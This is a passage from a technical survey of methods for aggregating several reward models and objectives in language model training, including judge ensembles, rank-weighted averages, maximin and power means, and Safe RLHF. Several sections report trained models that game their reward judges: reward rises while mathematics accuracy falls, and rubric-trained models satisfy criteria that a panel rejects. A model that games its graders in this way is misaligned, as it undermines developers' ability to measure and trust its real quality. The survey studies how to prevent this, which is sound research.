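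Coste and colleagues' penalty would rarely lower a score in this way. If m models agree and one model's score then rises by d, the penalised score falls only when d > m/(λ(m − 1)). With five models and λ = 0.5, d has to exceed 2.5 points on the reward scale. At moderate settings, the penalty mostly makes a suspicious increase smaller.

### What later studies do with disagreement

The case for penalising an ensemble's variance looks weaker in late 2026 than it did in 2023. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining five reward models to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The uncertainty penalty chose a correct answer for 13 of 120 test problems and the plain mean for 12. No rule was clearly better than the mean, but the language model that wrote the answers was weak, which left little room for the rules to differ. The ensemble did beat single models. Kohli found that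 established methods of weighting judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

Averaging alone doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the average verdict of four evaluator models gave a smoother training signal than one evaluator, but with longer training the reward still rose while accuracy in mathematics fell.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, use disagreement to discard responses. If two judges' ratings differ by more than a threshold, the response gets the average reward of its group, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench:

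| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 |
| The same pair, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same pair, dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

The results are sensitive to the threshold for dropping responses. On a subset of the test, dropping 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273 and dropping 14% to 0.251. This pattern may partly reflect chance differences between training runs, which the reported intervals do not cover. On science questions, the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

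Dropping is not monotone, because a response that is already above its group's average loses its advantage if one judge raises its rating too far. The rule also treats a poor response as average for its group when the judges disagree about it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that it may discard cases in which a single judge correctly flagged a safety problem.

Another approach looks for unusual responses instead of disagreement. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's prediction error is large on atypical responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. In best-of-n sampling on school mathematics with 512 candidates, accuracy was 81.1%, against 71.5% with the reward model alone. The method can penalise an unusual response that every member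 of an ensemble would overrate, but it can also penalise an unusually good one.

### A test for a set of rewards

A set of scores such as 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 looks the same whether it comes from estimation error or from differences between goods. A practitioner needs outside information to tell them apart:

1. **Ask whether perfect graders would agree.** Reward models that predict the same preference would all give the same score if they made no errors. Perfect graders of accuracy and safety would still give different scores.
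2. **Check the widest gaps.** Have experts, or an exact check where one exists, regrade responses whose scores are far apart. If the gaps close, they were errors. If they remain, they are differences between goods, and any penalty on them should be monotone.
3. **Measure what disagreement predicts.** For gaps that are errors, compare responses with the same mean score but different variances. If those with a variance of 0.03 have a true quality of 0.48 and those with no variance have 0.60, the data support λ = 0.12/0.03 = 4. If the two groups are equally good, there is no reason for a penalty.
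4. **Check high scores on which all graders agree.** This is the only step that can find errors the graders share.

The checks need repeating during training because the model's responses change. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small trusted set to find shared errors and choose a voting rule. Given 100 labelled examples for each of eight factuality datasets, their selection method chose plain majority voting every time.

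Comparing judges against one trusted reference is not enough to measure their shared error if the reference also makes errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the reference scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the other judges. Using two references with unrelated errors, such as an exact check and an expert, solves this problem, because the noise cancels in the covariance between the errors measured against one reference and those measured against the other.

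*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward both when an ensemble disagrees and when human annotators do. But annotators may disagree because some made careless errors or because they want different things. Asking the same people again helps to separate the two, because careless ratings change while differences in values tend to persist.

### Several judges for each objective

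Many training runs contain both kinds of dispersion. Suppose three judges score a response's helpfulness at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 and its safety at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The six scores have a variance of 0.07, which splits into two parts:

- 0.03 is the average variance between judges of the same objective.
- 0.04 is the variance between the objectives' averages, 0.9 and 0.5.

A penalty on all six scores treats both parts alike. SoftMin at k = 2 gives 0.62 for the six scores but 0.66 for the two averages, so uncertainty about safety lowers the score as if it were more unevenness.

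The clearer approach is to combine the judges' scores separately for each objective, then combine the objectives with a monotone aggregator. The first step can be cautious where that matters, for example by subtracting a fixed margin from safety but not from format. Because only the second step has to be monotone, the first can also lower an estimate when one judge's score rises sharply, if the trusted examples support that.

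Some judge error remains after the first step, and it makes the objectives look more uneven than they are. If each judge's error has a variance of 0.06, averaging three judges reduces it to 0.02 when they are independent, but only to about 0.042 with the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among frontier judges. For two objectives with unrelated errors, half of the remaining error variance is added to the expected variance between them. This adds 0.01 with independent judges and 0.021 with correlated ones, and the larger figure is about half of the 0.04 in the example. RVPO's test with corrupted verdicts showed a related effect, in which random verdicts gained weight as though they revealed a weakness.

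*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) evaluates rubric training in the same order, taking a three-model panel's consensus on each criterion before adding up the criteria. With a weak training judge on medical questions, the share of criteria the judge counted as newly satisfied that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with a strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.

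Even with the strong judge, graders using the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Better judges reduced the error in the listed criteria but could not correct for criteria the rubric left out.

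## The worst objective and rank-weighted averages

Once each objective has a single score, a designer must choose a monotone aggregator to combine the scores. The minimum, which scores a response by its lowest reward, satisfies every axiom of coherence, and so does a family of averages that lie between the minimum and the plain mean.

### Weights that belong to ranks

Sort a response's rewards from lowest to highest and write them as r_(1) ≤ ... ≤ r_(m). A rank-weighted average is

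A(r) = w_1 r_(1) + ... + w_m r_(m),

where the weights are non-negative, sum to one and never increase from the worst rank to the best. In an ordinary weighted average, a weight of 0.4 might belong to safety. Here it belongs to whichever objective has a given rank.

Three of the axioms follow almost immediately. Raising a reward cannot lower any entry of the sorted list, so the score is monotone. Adding c to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change their order, so the score is also translation invariant and positively homogeneous. Concavity follows from an equivalent formula in Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, which assigns the m weights to the objectives in every possible order and takes the lowest total. That total comes from putting the largest weight on the smallest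 reward, the next largest on the next smallest, and so on. Each assignment gives a weighted sum of the rewards, and the minimum of several weighted sums is concave.

Concavity fails if a better rank has more weight than a worse one. Suppose the score is the second-lowest reward, the counterpart of Value at Risk. Responses with rewards (0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 1) both score 1, but the average of the two vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1), scores 0.5.

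Several fields arrived at the same formula. The economist John Weymark studied it in 1981 as the generalised Gini welfare function, with people's incomes as the entries. In finance it is the spectral risk measure, which Carlo Acerbi introduced in 2002, with a portfolio's equally likely payoffs as the entries and the risk equal to minus the score. Decision theorists call it the ordered weighted average, a term Ronald Yager introduced in 1988 that allows the weights to run in any order. *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (2024) applies the version with decreasing weights to the exposure that different groups receive in search rankings.

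Here are five members of the family for a response with 0.8 on accuracy, 0.6 on helpfulness, 0.9 on format and 0.3 on safety:

| Aggregator | Weights, from lowest reward to highest | Score | Gain if format rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.025 |
| Mean minus mean absolute difference | 0.4375, 0.3125, 0.1875, 0.0625 | 0.525 | 0.006 |
| Weights that halve at each rank | 0.533, 0.267, 0.133, 0.067 | 0.487 | 0.007 |
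| CVaR over the worst half | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The second row is one of Ogryczak's mean-and-dispersion scores, with the largest coefficient in his table. Its weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

Every rank-weighted average is a mixture of CVaRs. The average of the k lowest rewards has a share of k(w_k − w_(k+1)) in the mixture, where w_(m+1) counts as zero. In the second row, the shares are 1/8, 1/4, 3/8 and 1/4, and the averages of the one, two, three and four lowest rewards are 0.3, 0.45, 0.567 and 0.65, so the mixture is again 0.525. Equitable dominance compares the running totals used to compute these averages. If one response equitably dominates another, it therefore scores at least as high under any non-increasing rank weights, and a designer can rank the pair without settling on specific weights.

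### Additivity when the order is the same

Many coherent, symmetric aggregators are not rank-weighted averages. The mean minus the standard semideviation is one. The property that singles out the family is additivity for vectors ranked in the same order:

A(r + s) = A(r) + A(s) if no objective is ahead of another in r and behind it in s.

This forces the formula because, on vectors whose entries run from lowest to highest, additivity and homogeneity make A linear, so it is a weighted sum with fixed weights. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative, and translation invariance makes them sum to one. Symmetry extends the formula to vectors in any order. Concavity makes the weights non-increasing, because evening out two neighbouring entries must not lower the score.

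In finance, the axiom concerns hedging. Two positions that rise and fall together cannot hedge each other, so merging them should not reduce the capital they need. An agent that earns rewards in stages is a rough parallel. Suppose the lower objective gets a weight of 2/3 and the higher gets 1/3. If the first stage earns 0.3 on safety and 0.9 on helpfulness, and the second earns 0.2 and 0.6, the stages score 0.5 and 0.33. Their total rewards, (0.5, 1.5), score 0.83, which is the sum of the two scores. If the second stage instead earns 0.6 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, it still scores 0.33 alone, but it offsets the first stage's low safety reward, and the total, (0.9, 1.1), scores 0.97.

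This is reasonable if the rewards add up for one user. For a single response, though, a drawback of the axiom is that the size of the gap between two rewards never affects the rate of exchange between them. With the same weights, a gain of 0.1 in the lower reward offsets a loss of 0.2 in the higher one when the rewards are 0.1 and 0.9, and also when they are 0.5 and 0.9. A designer who thinks safety is far more urgent at 0.1 than at 0.5 cannot express this with rank weights, because safety is the lowest reward in both cases. SoftMin can express it, but only by giving up positive homogeneity. At k = 2, it gives the lower reward about five times the weight of the higher one in the first case and 2.2 times in the second.

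### Ties under the minimum

The minimum is monotone only in the weak sense that an improvement never lowers the score. In the table, better formatting does not raise the score, and neither would better accuracy or helpfulness. A response rated 0.3 on every objective ties with the one in the table, although it is worse on three objectives and better on none. Siddique and colleagues reject plain maximin for this reason, since it may select a result that could still be improved.

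Lexicographic maximin, or leximin, breaks the ties. It compares the lowest rewards first, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. Under leximin, the response in the table beats one that scores 0.3 on every objective, because its second-lowest reward is 0.6. Ogryczak defines max-min fairness equivalently, by comparing running totals of the rewards, sorted from lowest to highest, in order.

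Training needs a single number, however, and no single number can reproduce leximin when rewards vary continuously, though one can if rewards come in steps. For rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, rank weights that fall by a factor of 11 at each rank, from the worst reward to the best, give the same ranking as leximin, because one step at a lower rank outweighs any differences at the higher ranks. With four objectives, the best reward gets 1/1331 of the weight of the worst, so it would have almost no effect on training.

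A milder fix is to add 90% of the minimum to 10% of the mean, which is also a rank-weighted average. The response in the table then scores 0.335, higher than a response with 0.3 on every reward, and each reward gets at least 2.5% of the weight.

Leximin is as severe as the minimum. Both rank a response that scores 0.31 on all four objectives above one that scores 0.3 on one objective and 0.9 on the other three. That might be defensible if the 0.3 is for safety, but it is hard to defend if the 0.3 is for format, and a symmetric rule must treat both cases the same way.

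### Maximin between groups of users

The best-known use of maximin in language model training applies it to groups of people rather than to objectives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons of responses. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on how badly this can serve a group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

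Their method first learns several reward models by alternating between assigning each user to the model that best explains that user's choices and retraining each model on its assigned users. It then trains the language model, at every step finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the language model toward that group's preferences. The entries of the list are averages over responses, so this is scoring on averages, with groups in place of objectives.

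In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward model produced text that was positive but long-winded, while the maximin version's was both positive and short.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model from 2023, with GPT-4 playing the human annotators. Each of three datasets contained two groups with different tastes. In the first, a single reward model predicted the choices of both groups about equally well when they were the same size, at 66.8% and 70.4%. With ten users in one group for each user in the other, its accuracy for the minority fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The method's own clustering sorted every user correctly after four rounds. This table gives the percentage of comparisons with the original Tulu2-7B that each trained model won, by the standards of the two groups:

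| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

The fair comparison for MaxMin-RLHF is with the middle row, because both learned from equal groups. MaxMin-RLHF's win rate for the worse-served group is higher by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points on the three datasets. The evaluation used only 50 instructions, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 points and the size of the improvement is uncertain. The much larger gaps to the bottom row come partly from the unbalanced data.

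Chakraborty and colleagues make the egalitarian argument that society should raise its worst-off members first. This argument applies to objectives only by analogy, because objectives are not people.

### Generalised Gini in reinforcement learning

Siddique and colleagues trained agents on the generalised Gini function, with weights that halve at each rank. They used three simulations. In one, an agent manages a population of endangered sea otters and the abalone they eat, and each species' density is a reward. In another, it controls the traffic lights at a crossing of four roads. In the third, it divides a data centre's bandwidth among 16 computers. They adapted standard learning algorithms and averaged the results over 20 to 50 runs.

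In all three settings, the adapted algorithms achieved higher generalised Gini scores than the originals and smaller relative differences between the entries. The otters and abalone had more equal densities and a higher minimum, but a lower total. The higher Gini scores are expected, because the adapted algorithms were trained on that measure. The limited loss in the average in the traffic simulation is more informative.

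If each entry gets half the weight of the one ranked just below it, the four lowest of 16 entries have 94% of the weight, and the highest has about one part in 65,000. A designer who used halving weights on a 17-item rubric would come close to training on the worst few items alone.

Siddique and colleagues apply the function to average returns, and *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that only this order can guarantee fair treatment of the objectives. The argument makes sense for roads, where drivers who wait today can go first tomorrow, so a random policy can be fairer than any fixed one. For chatbot answers that go to different people, the same order would reward choosing at random between a useless answer and an unsafe one. One of the adapted algorithms, a version of deep Q-learning, instead optimises the expected Gini score, which is a lower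 bound on the Gini score of the average returns because the function is concave.

### Maximin on a language model's own rewards

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies maximin to reward components while a model writes. Its method, RMOD, draws 16 candidate continuations of 16 tokens each and predicts each candidate's eventual reward on every objective. It then finds the objective weights that are least favourable to the model, picks the candidate with the highest weighted total, and repeats. The parameter λ controls how far the weights concentrate on the worst objective.

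They tested it with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The worst-case win rate is the share of prompts on which a response's lower reward exceeds the lower reward of the original model's response. With GPT-4o as the judge, the results were:

| Method | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses | 57.9% |
| Same decoding with equal weights | 57.6% |
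| GRPO with equal weights | 54.6% |

Even if all 1,024 test prompts were used, each figure would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the lead over equal weights could be due to chance. When the same reward models guided the decoding and scored the responses, RMOD's advantage over the baselines reached 20%. With five objectives on another dataset, RMOD raised safety, which equal weights had sacrificed. RMOD stayed ahead of equal weights with up to ten objectives, but the lowest reward under both methods fell as objectives were added.

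RMOD's last step chooses by a weighted sum, so it can miss a balanced candidate that has the highest minimum score, such as (0.4, 0.4) when the alternatives are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

When training targets the worst objective, the results depend heavily on the model. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* tested smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, a smoothed method that focuses on the largest shortfall from an ideal score. The objectives were accuracy, brevity and clarity in mathematics. On Qwen3-1.7B, the method improved all three, while a linear sum lost accuracy. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it lost accuracy, as did nearly every other method tested. The hard minimum that Montero and colleagues tried on medical rubrics scored zero at the end of one run with a 7-billion-parameter model.

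Taking the minimum over only part of the list has done better. For pass-or-fail criteria, a group's minimum is the same as requiring every criterion in the group to hold. The grouped rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* takes the minimum within each group and a weighted mean across groups, and it beat the plain sum on both of the paper's measures.

Nobody seems to have trained a language model on a rank-weighted average of its reward components that lies between the mean and the minimum.

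### One objective that blocks the rest

An objective that no response can satisfy brings training on the minimum to a halt. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* proves a result that explains why. After a small training step, the expected reward on objective j changes by approximately

η × Cov(r_j, A(r)),

where η is the step size and the covariance is taken over the model's responses to a prompt. If every response scores 0 on one objective and at least 0 on the others, the minimum is always 0. A constant has no covariance with anything, so no objective improves, including those the model could easily learn. With weights of 7, 5, 3 and 1 sixteenths, the other three objectives still share 9/16 of the weight, and training continues.

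When all the responses in the sample are equally unsafe, withholding credit for good formatting doesn't make the model safer, even though an unsafe response may not deserve that credit.

Noise does similar damage. Suppose one of four graders gives random scores between 0 and 1, and a good response earns 0.8 on the other three objectives while a poorer one earns 0.6. The mean separates the two by 0.15 on average. The minimum separates them by only 0.06, because the random score is often the lowest. The weights in sixteenths separate them by 0.135, so moving a short way from the minimum provides most of the protection against noise.

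Even when rewards are reliable and attainable, training on the minimum can swing from one objective to another. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Multi-Task GRPO*, with reasoning tasks in place of objectives. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on its worst task, nearly all the weight went to that task until another became worse, and an arithmetic game called Countdown received almost none after the early steps. *APPA* (2026), which trains on the preferences of several user groups, avoids the strict minimum for the same reason, since the minimum discards every other group's reward and may stall. APPA uses a smoothed minimum while the groups' rewards are far apart and returns to the plain average once they are nearly equal.

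Ramesh and colleagues based each task's weight on its recent improvement as well as its reward, so a weak task that is already learning quickly gets less extra weight. They also resampled prompts until each task supplied its intended share of the prompts that produce a training signal. Without resampling, a hard task can have a large weight but little influence, because many of its prompts get only failed responses and so produce no signal. On nine tasks, accuracy on the worst task was 16 points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards prompts without a signal. Putting more emphasis on the worst task lowered the average accuracy.

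Ramesh and colleagues choose the worst task by its raw reward, because GRPO's standardised objective, like a Z-score, can be zero both when every response fails and when every response succeeds. The same reasoning applies directly to rewards within a response, but raw rewards avoid the problem only if the graders are accurate and use comparable scales. Their tasks had answers that a program could check, and they leave open how well their weighting works without such answers.

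## Concave transforms and thresholds: soft maximin agents and constrained training

Rank weights cannot make a safety score of 0.1 more urgent than one of 0.5. A sum of the kind that Parfit's Priority View suggests can, because it applies an increasing concave function f, steep at low values and flatter at high ones, to each reward:

A(r) = f(r_1) + ... + f(r_m).

The score is monotone because f is increasing, and concave because a sum of concave functions is concave. The function can differ between objectives, but then the score is no longer symmetric. The score also loses translation invariance and, for most choices of f, positive homogeneity. Setting a minimum level for safety and maximising the other rewards sacrifices similar properties.

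### A function that is steep for losses

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, looked for a compromise between maximin and the plain sum. Their main proposal is SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion:

- f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero
- f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

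The two pieces meet at zero with the same slope:

| Reward x | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | −19.1 | −1.72 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 3.93 |
| Slope | 20.1 | 2.72 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The exponential piece makes an agent avoid large losses on any objective, and the logarithm keeps gains worth pursuing. Smith and colleagues also tried the exponential piece alone, called ELA, but it can never exceed 1, so raising a reward from 3 to 50 adds only 0.05, compared with 2.55 under SFELLA. They also wanted f(0) = 0, so that an agent can compare an action with doing nothing, and to avoid choosing a threshold in advance.

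They tested these functions in four small grid worlds from earlier research on agents that avoid side effects. Each agent has a performance objective and an alignment objective:

- **BreakableBottles:** the agent delivers two bottles. If it carries both at once, it may drop one, and dropped bottles break.
- **UnbreakableBottles:** the same task, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
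- **Doors:** the quickest route leaves doors open. The agent should take the same route and close them behind it.
- **Sokoban:** a box blocks the way. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, and pushing it aside takes more steps.

Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a threshold rule from the same earlier research. The rule first brings the alignment objective up to a set level and only then maximises performance. They scored the agents on a combination of both objectives that heavily penalises damage. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, and they repeated every run 100 times. SFELLA transformed the agent's estimates of total future reward on each objective, so it scored averages.

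After training, the best new function and the threshold rule performed almost equally well. The differences appeared during learning, when mistakes also count if an agent learns in the real world. Smith and colleagues also multiplied one objective or the other by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, which makes nine settings with the original. The last two columns give the best of the nine:

| Environment | SFELLA | Threshold rule | Plain sum | SFELLA, best setting | Plain sum, best setting |
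|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 6.54 | 6.05 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 28.74 | 28.77 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 8.29 | 5.75 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 10.92 | 10.86 |

SFELLA clearly beat the threshold rule in BreakableBottles and clearly lost to it in Sokoban. Smith and colleagues suggest that in Sokoban it may be especially important to get alignment right before pursuing the goal, as the threshold rule does. With well-chosen weights, a plain sum came close to SFELLA everywhere except in Doors (last column). Much of SFELLA's advantage over the sum is therefore that it needs less tuning, although SFELLA also needed tuning in Sokoban.

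To find out why SFELLA learned faster in BreakableBottles, they rounded the agent's estimates before transforming them. SFELLA scored 6.61 when alignment was rounded to the nearest 0.01, but only 1.39, below the threshold rule, when it was rounded to the nearest 100. This fits their explanation that an agent learns faster if every small change affects its score. The threshold rule ignores performance until alignment reaches the set level and ignores alignment afterwards. In UnbreakableBottles, though, coarser rounding of alignment slightly improved the result.

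In another test, Smith and colleagues transformed the reward at each step instead of the estimated total. SFELLA then lost its lead in BreakableBottles and did much worse than the threshold rule in Doors. They expected the two versions to agree in the long run, but this holds only if there is a single reward. Ten penalties of −1 give about −17 if the agent transforms each one and adds the results, and about −22,000 if it adds them before transforming the total. A language model that receives one reward vector for a finished response avoids this problem, but the example shows how strongly an exponential depends on the size of its inputs.

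### Where zero lies

SFELLA treats a reward differently depending on whether it is above or below zero, so moving the zero can change which response wins:

| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | (−1, 3) | (0, 0) |
| SFELLA score | −0.33 | **0** |
| Rewards after adding 1 to each | (0, 4) | (1, 1) |
| SFELLA score | **1.61** | 1.39 |

The plain sum is higher for the first response in both cases. A designer using SFELLA has to know what a reward of zero means on each objective. This is clear for a count of broken bottles, but a reward model trained only on comparisons has no meaningful zero.

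ELA is an exception when the same constant is added to every reward. This multiplies every term exp(−r_j) by the same factor, so the ranking of responses stays the same. ELA ranks single responses exactly as SoftMin does at k = 1, because both depend only on the sum of those terms. Adding a constant to only one objective's reward can still change the ranking under both.

ELA and SoftMin nevertheless train a model differently. Suppose one model gives answers worth (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal probability, and another gives answers worth (1, 0) or (0, 1). The ELA sum averages 0.63 for both models, while SoftMin at k = 1 averages 0.5 for the first and 0.38 for the second. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so under ELA, SFELLA or any other sum of transformed rewards, it makes no difference whether successes on the two objectives occur in the same answer. Such a sum penalises low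 rewards wherever they occur, but gives no extra credit for being helpful and safe in the same answer. SoftMin does, because it takes a logarithm after adding.

### Power means and the axioms behind them

Power means also transform each reward, but then reverse the transformation after averaging:

M_p(r) = (the average of r_j^p)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks responses in the same order as the Nash product. As p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. The rewards cannot be negative.

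Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives power means from axioms about the welfare of groups of people. Here are the axioms with objectives in place of groups:

| Axiom | Meaning for objectives | Do coherent aggregators satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | If all rewards are positive, raising any of them raises the score | Only the weaker form, in which the score never falls |
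| Symmetry | It does not matter which objective has which reward | Not always |
| Continuity | Tiny changes in the rewards cause no jumps in the ranking | Yes |
| Independence of unconcerned agents | If two responses have the same reward on an objective, its level does not affect which response is better | Not always |
| Multiplicative linearity | Doubling every reward doubles the score | Yes |
| Unit scale | A response worth 1 on every objective scores 1 | Yes |
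| Pigou-Dalton principle | Evening out the rewards does not lower the score | Yes, if they are symmetric |

The derivation starts from the independence axiom, which makes the ranking depend on a sum of transformed rewards. Rescaling every reward must not change the ranking, so the transformation has to be a power or a logarithm. Multiplicative linearity and unit scale then make the score a power mean with exponent p. The Pigou-Dalton principle limits p to 1 or less, which makes the power mean concave.

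Rank-weighted averages generally violate the independence axiom, which says that a score two responses share cannot affect which one wins. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 from the lowest score to the highest. The first response scores 0.2 on accuracy and 0.85 on safety, and the second scores 0.4 and 0.5. If both score 0.1 on format, the second wins by 0.267 to 0.258, but if both score 1 on format, the first wins by 0.55 to 0.533. Power means satisfy the axiom, which is attractive if the objectives are separate concerns.

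Translation invariance is missing from the list, and the plain mean and the minimum are the only power means with p ≤ 1 that satisfy it. The table shows the lopsided response, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. In the last two columns, a constant is added to every reward first and subtracted from the score afterwards:

| Power mean | Original | Constant of 1 | Constant of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
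| p = 1 (mean) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Cousins proves that if you add a constant to every objective's value, every power mean with a finite p approaches the plain mean as the constant grows. Reward models often return negative numbers. If a designer adds a large constant to make them positive, the geometric mean of the results gives almost no protection against a weak objective.

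Rewards near zero cause the opposite problem. When p is 0 or less, one reward of zero makes the whole score zero, so with pass-or-fail criteria the power mean equals the minimum. The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. If helpfulness is 1, raising safety from 0 to 0.01 raises the score from 0 to 0.1, so a small grading error can have a large effect. Cousins shows that estimating the geometric mean of two groups' welfare can take far more data than estimating either group's average, and that with unequal weights the amount needed has no upper limit.

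For this reason Cousins prefers to minimise a power mean of losses with p at least 1, which is no harder to estimate than the losses themselves. Recording safety as a rate of violations would allow this, but Cousins finds that no simple conversion between gains and losses preserves the trade-offs between groups, except for the mean and the worst case.

### Power means in language model training

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, apply Cousins's family to language models. Training directly on a power mean of the rewards means retraining whenever someone changes p or the weights. Their method replaces this with a series of weighted sums:

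1. Choose p, the weights and a level c. The target set contains every reward vector whose weighted power mean is at least c.
2. Measure the model's average reward on each objective.
3. Find the nearest point in the target set. The gap to that point on each objective determines the next weights.
4. Build a model for the weighted sum with those weights, and repeat.

Suppose the target is a minimum of 0.5 on each objective, and the model averages 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety. The nearest point in the target set is (0.7, 0.5), so all the weight goes to safety. The fourth step takes little compute if there is already a model trained for each objective, because multiplying the models' output probabilities, each raised to the power of its objective's weight, gives the best model for the weighted sum.

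Xiong and Singh tested this with Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, and reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They ran seven rounds and estimated the average rewards from 100 samples. The table shows the distance from the target set at p = 0.5, where smaller is better. "Fixed" means combining the same models with the original weights, which the first column lists with harmlessness first:

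| Weights | Helpfulness: projection | Helpfulness: fixed | Humour: projection | Humour: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.335 | 0.337 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.578 | 0.572 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.630 | 0.722 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 0.217 | 0.396 |

The method did much better than fixed weights when the second objective was helpfulness, but when it was humour the two were level in three of the five cases. The comparison also favours the method, because it is optimised for this distance and the fixed weights are not. The method's practical version still ends with a weighted combination of the individual models. The power mean is used only to choose the weights and is applied to average rewards, so it does not require each response to be balanced.

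Xiong and Singh also trained a model directly on the power mean, setting negative rewards to zero so that the formula would work. This model did worst in nine of the ten cases. They suspect that this clipping removes the training signal, because a reward that rises from −2 to −1 is still counted as zero.

They also compared their method with MaxMin-RLHF, using the minimum as the aggregator. On harmlessness and helpfulness, their method had the higher minimum, 0.034 against −0.135. On harmlessness and humour, MaxMin-RLHF had the higher minimum, with averages of (1.530, 1.146) against (1.097, 1.297) for their method, though the paper reports that their method performed better overall.

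### A limit on average harm

A constraint treats safety as a requirement and leaves the other objectives to be maximised. *Safe RLHF* does this for the average harm of a model's responses, in five steps:

1. Annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe or unsafe. They also rank answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and that of safe answers below it.
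3. The goal is the highest average R for which the average of C + d is at most zero, where d is a safety margin.
4. A multiplier λ turns the constraint into a penalty, and the language model trains on R − λC.
5. As training proceeds, λ changes according to ln λ_new = ln λ + αλJ, where J is a running average of C + d and α sets the speed.

With λ = 1 and α = 0.04, a J of 2 raises λ to 1.08, and a J of −2 lowers it to 0.92. The penalty therefore grows while the model breaks the limit and shrinks once it meets the limit. The formula keeps λ positive, so R − λC never falls when an answer becomes more helpful or less harmful. If training can't produce a model that meets the limit, λ keeps growing and helpfulness eventually stops mattering.

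The labels in the second step give the cost model a meaningful zero, which most learned rewards lack. The rankings also matter, since harmlessness improved much less when the researchers used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost.

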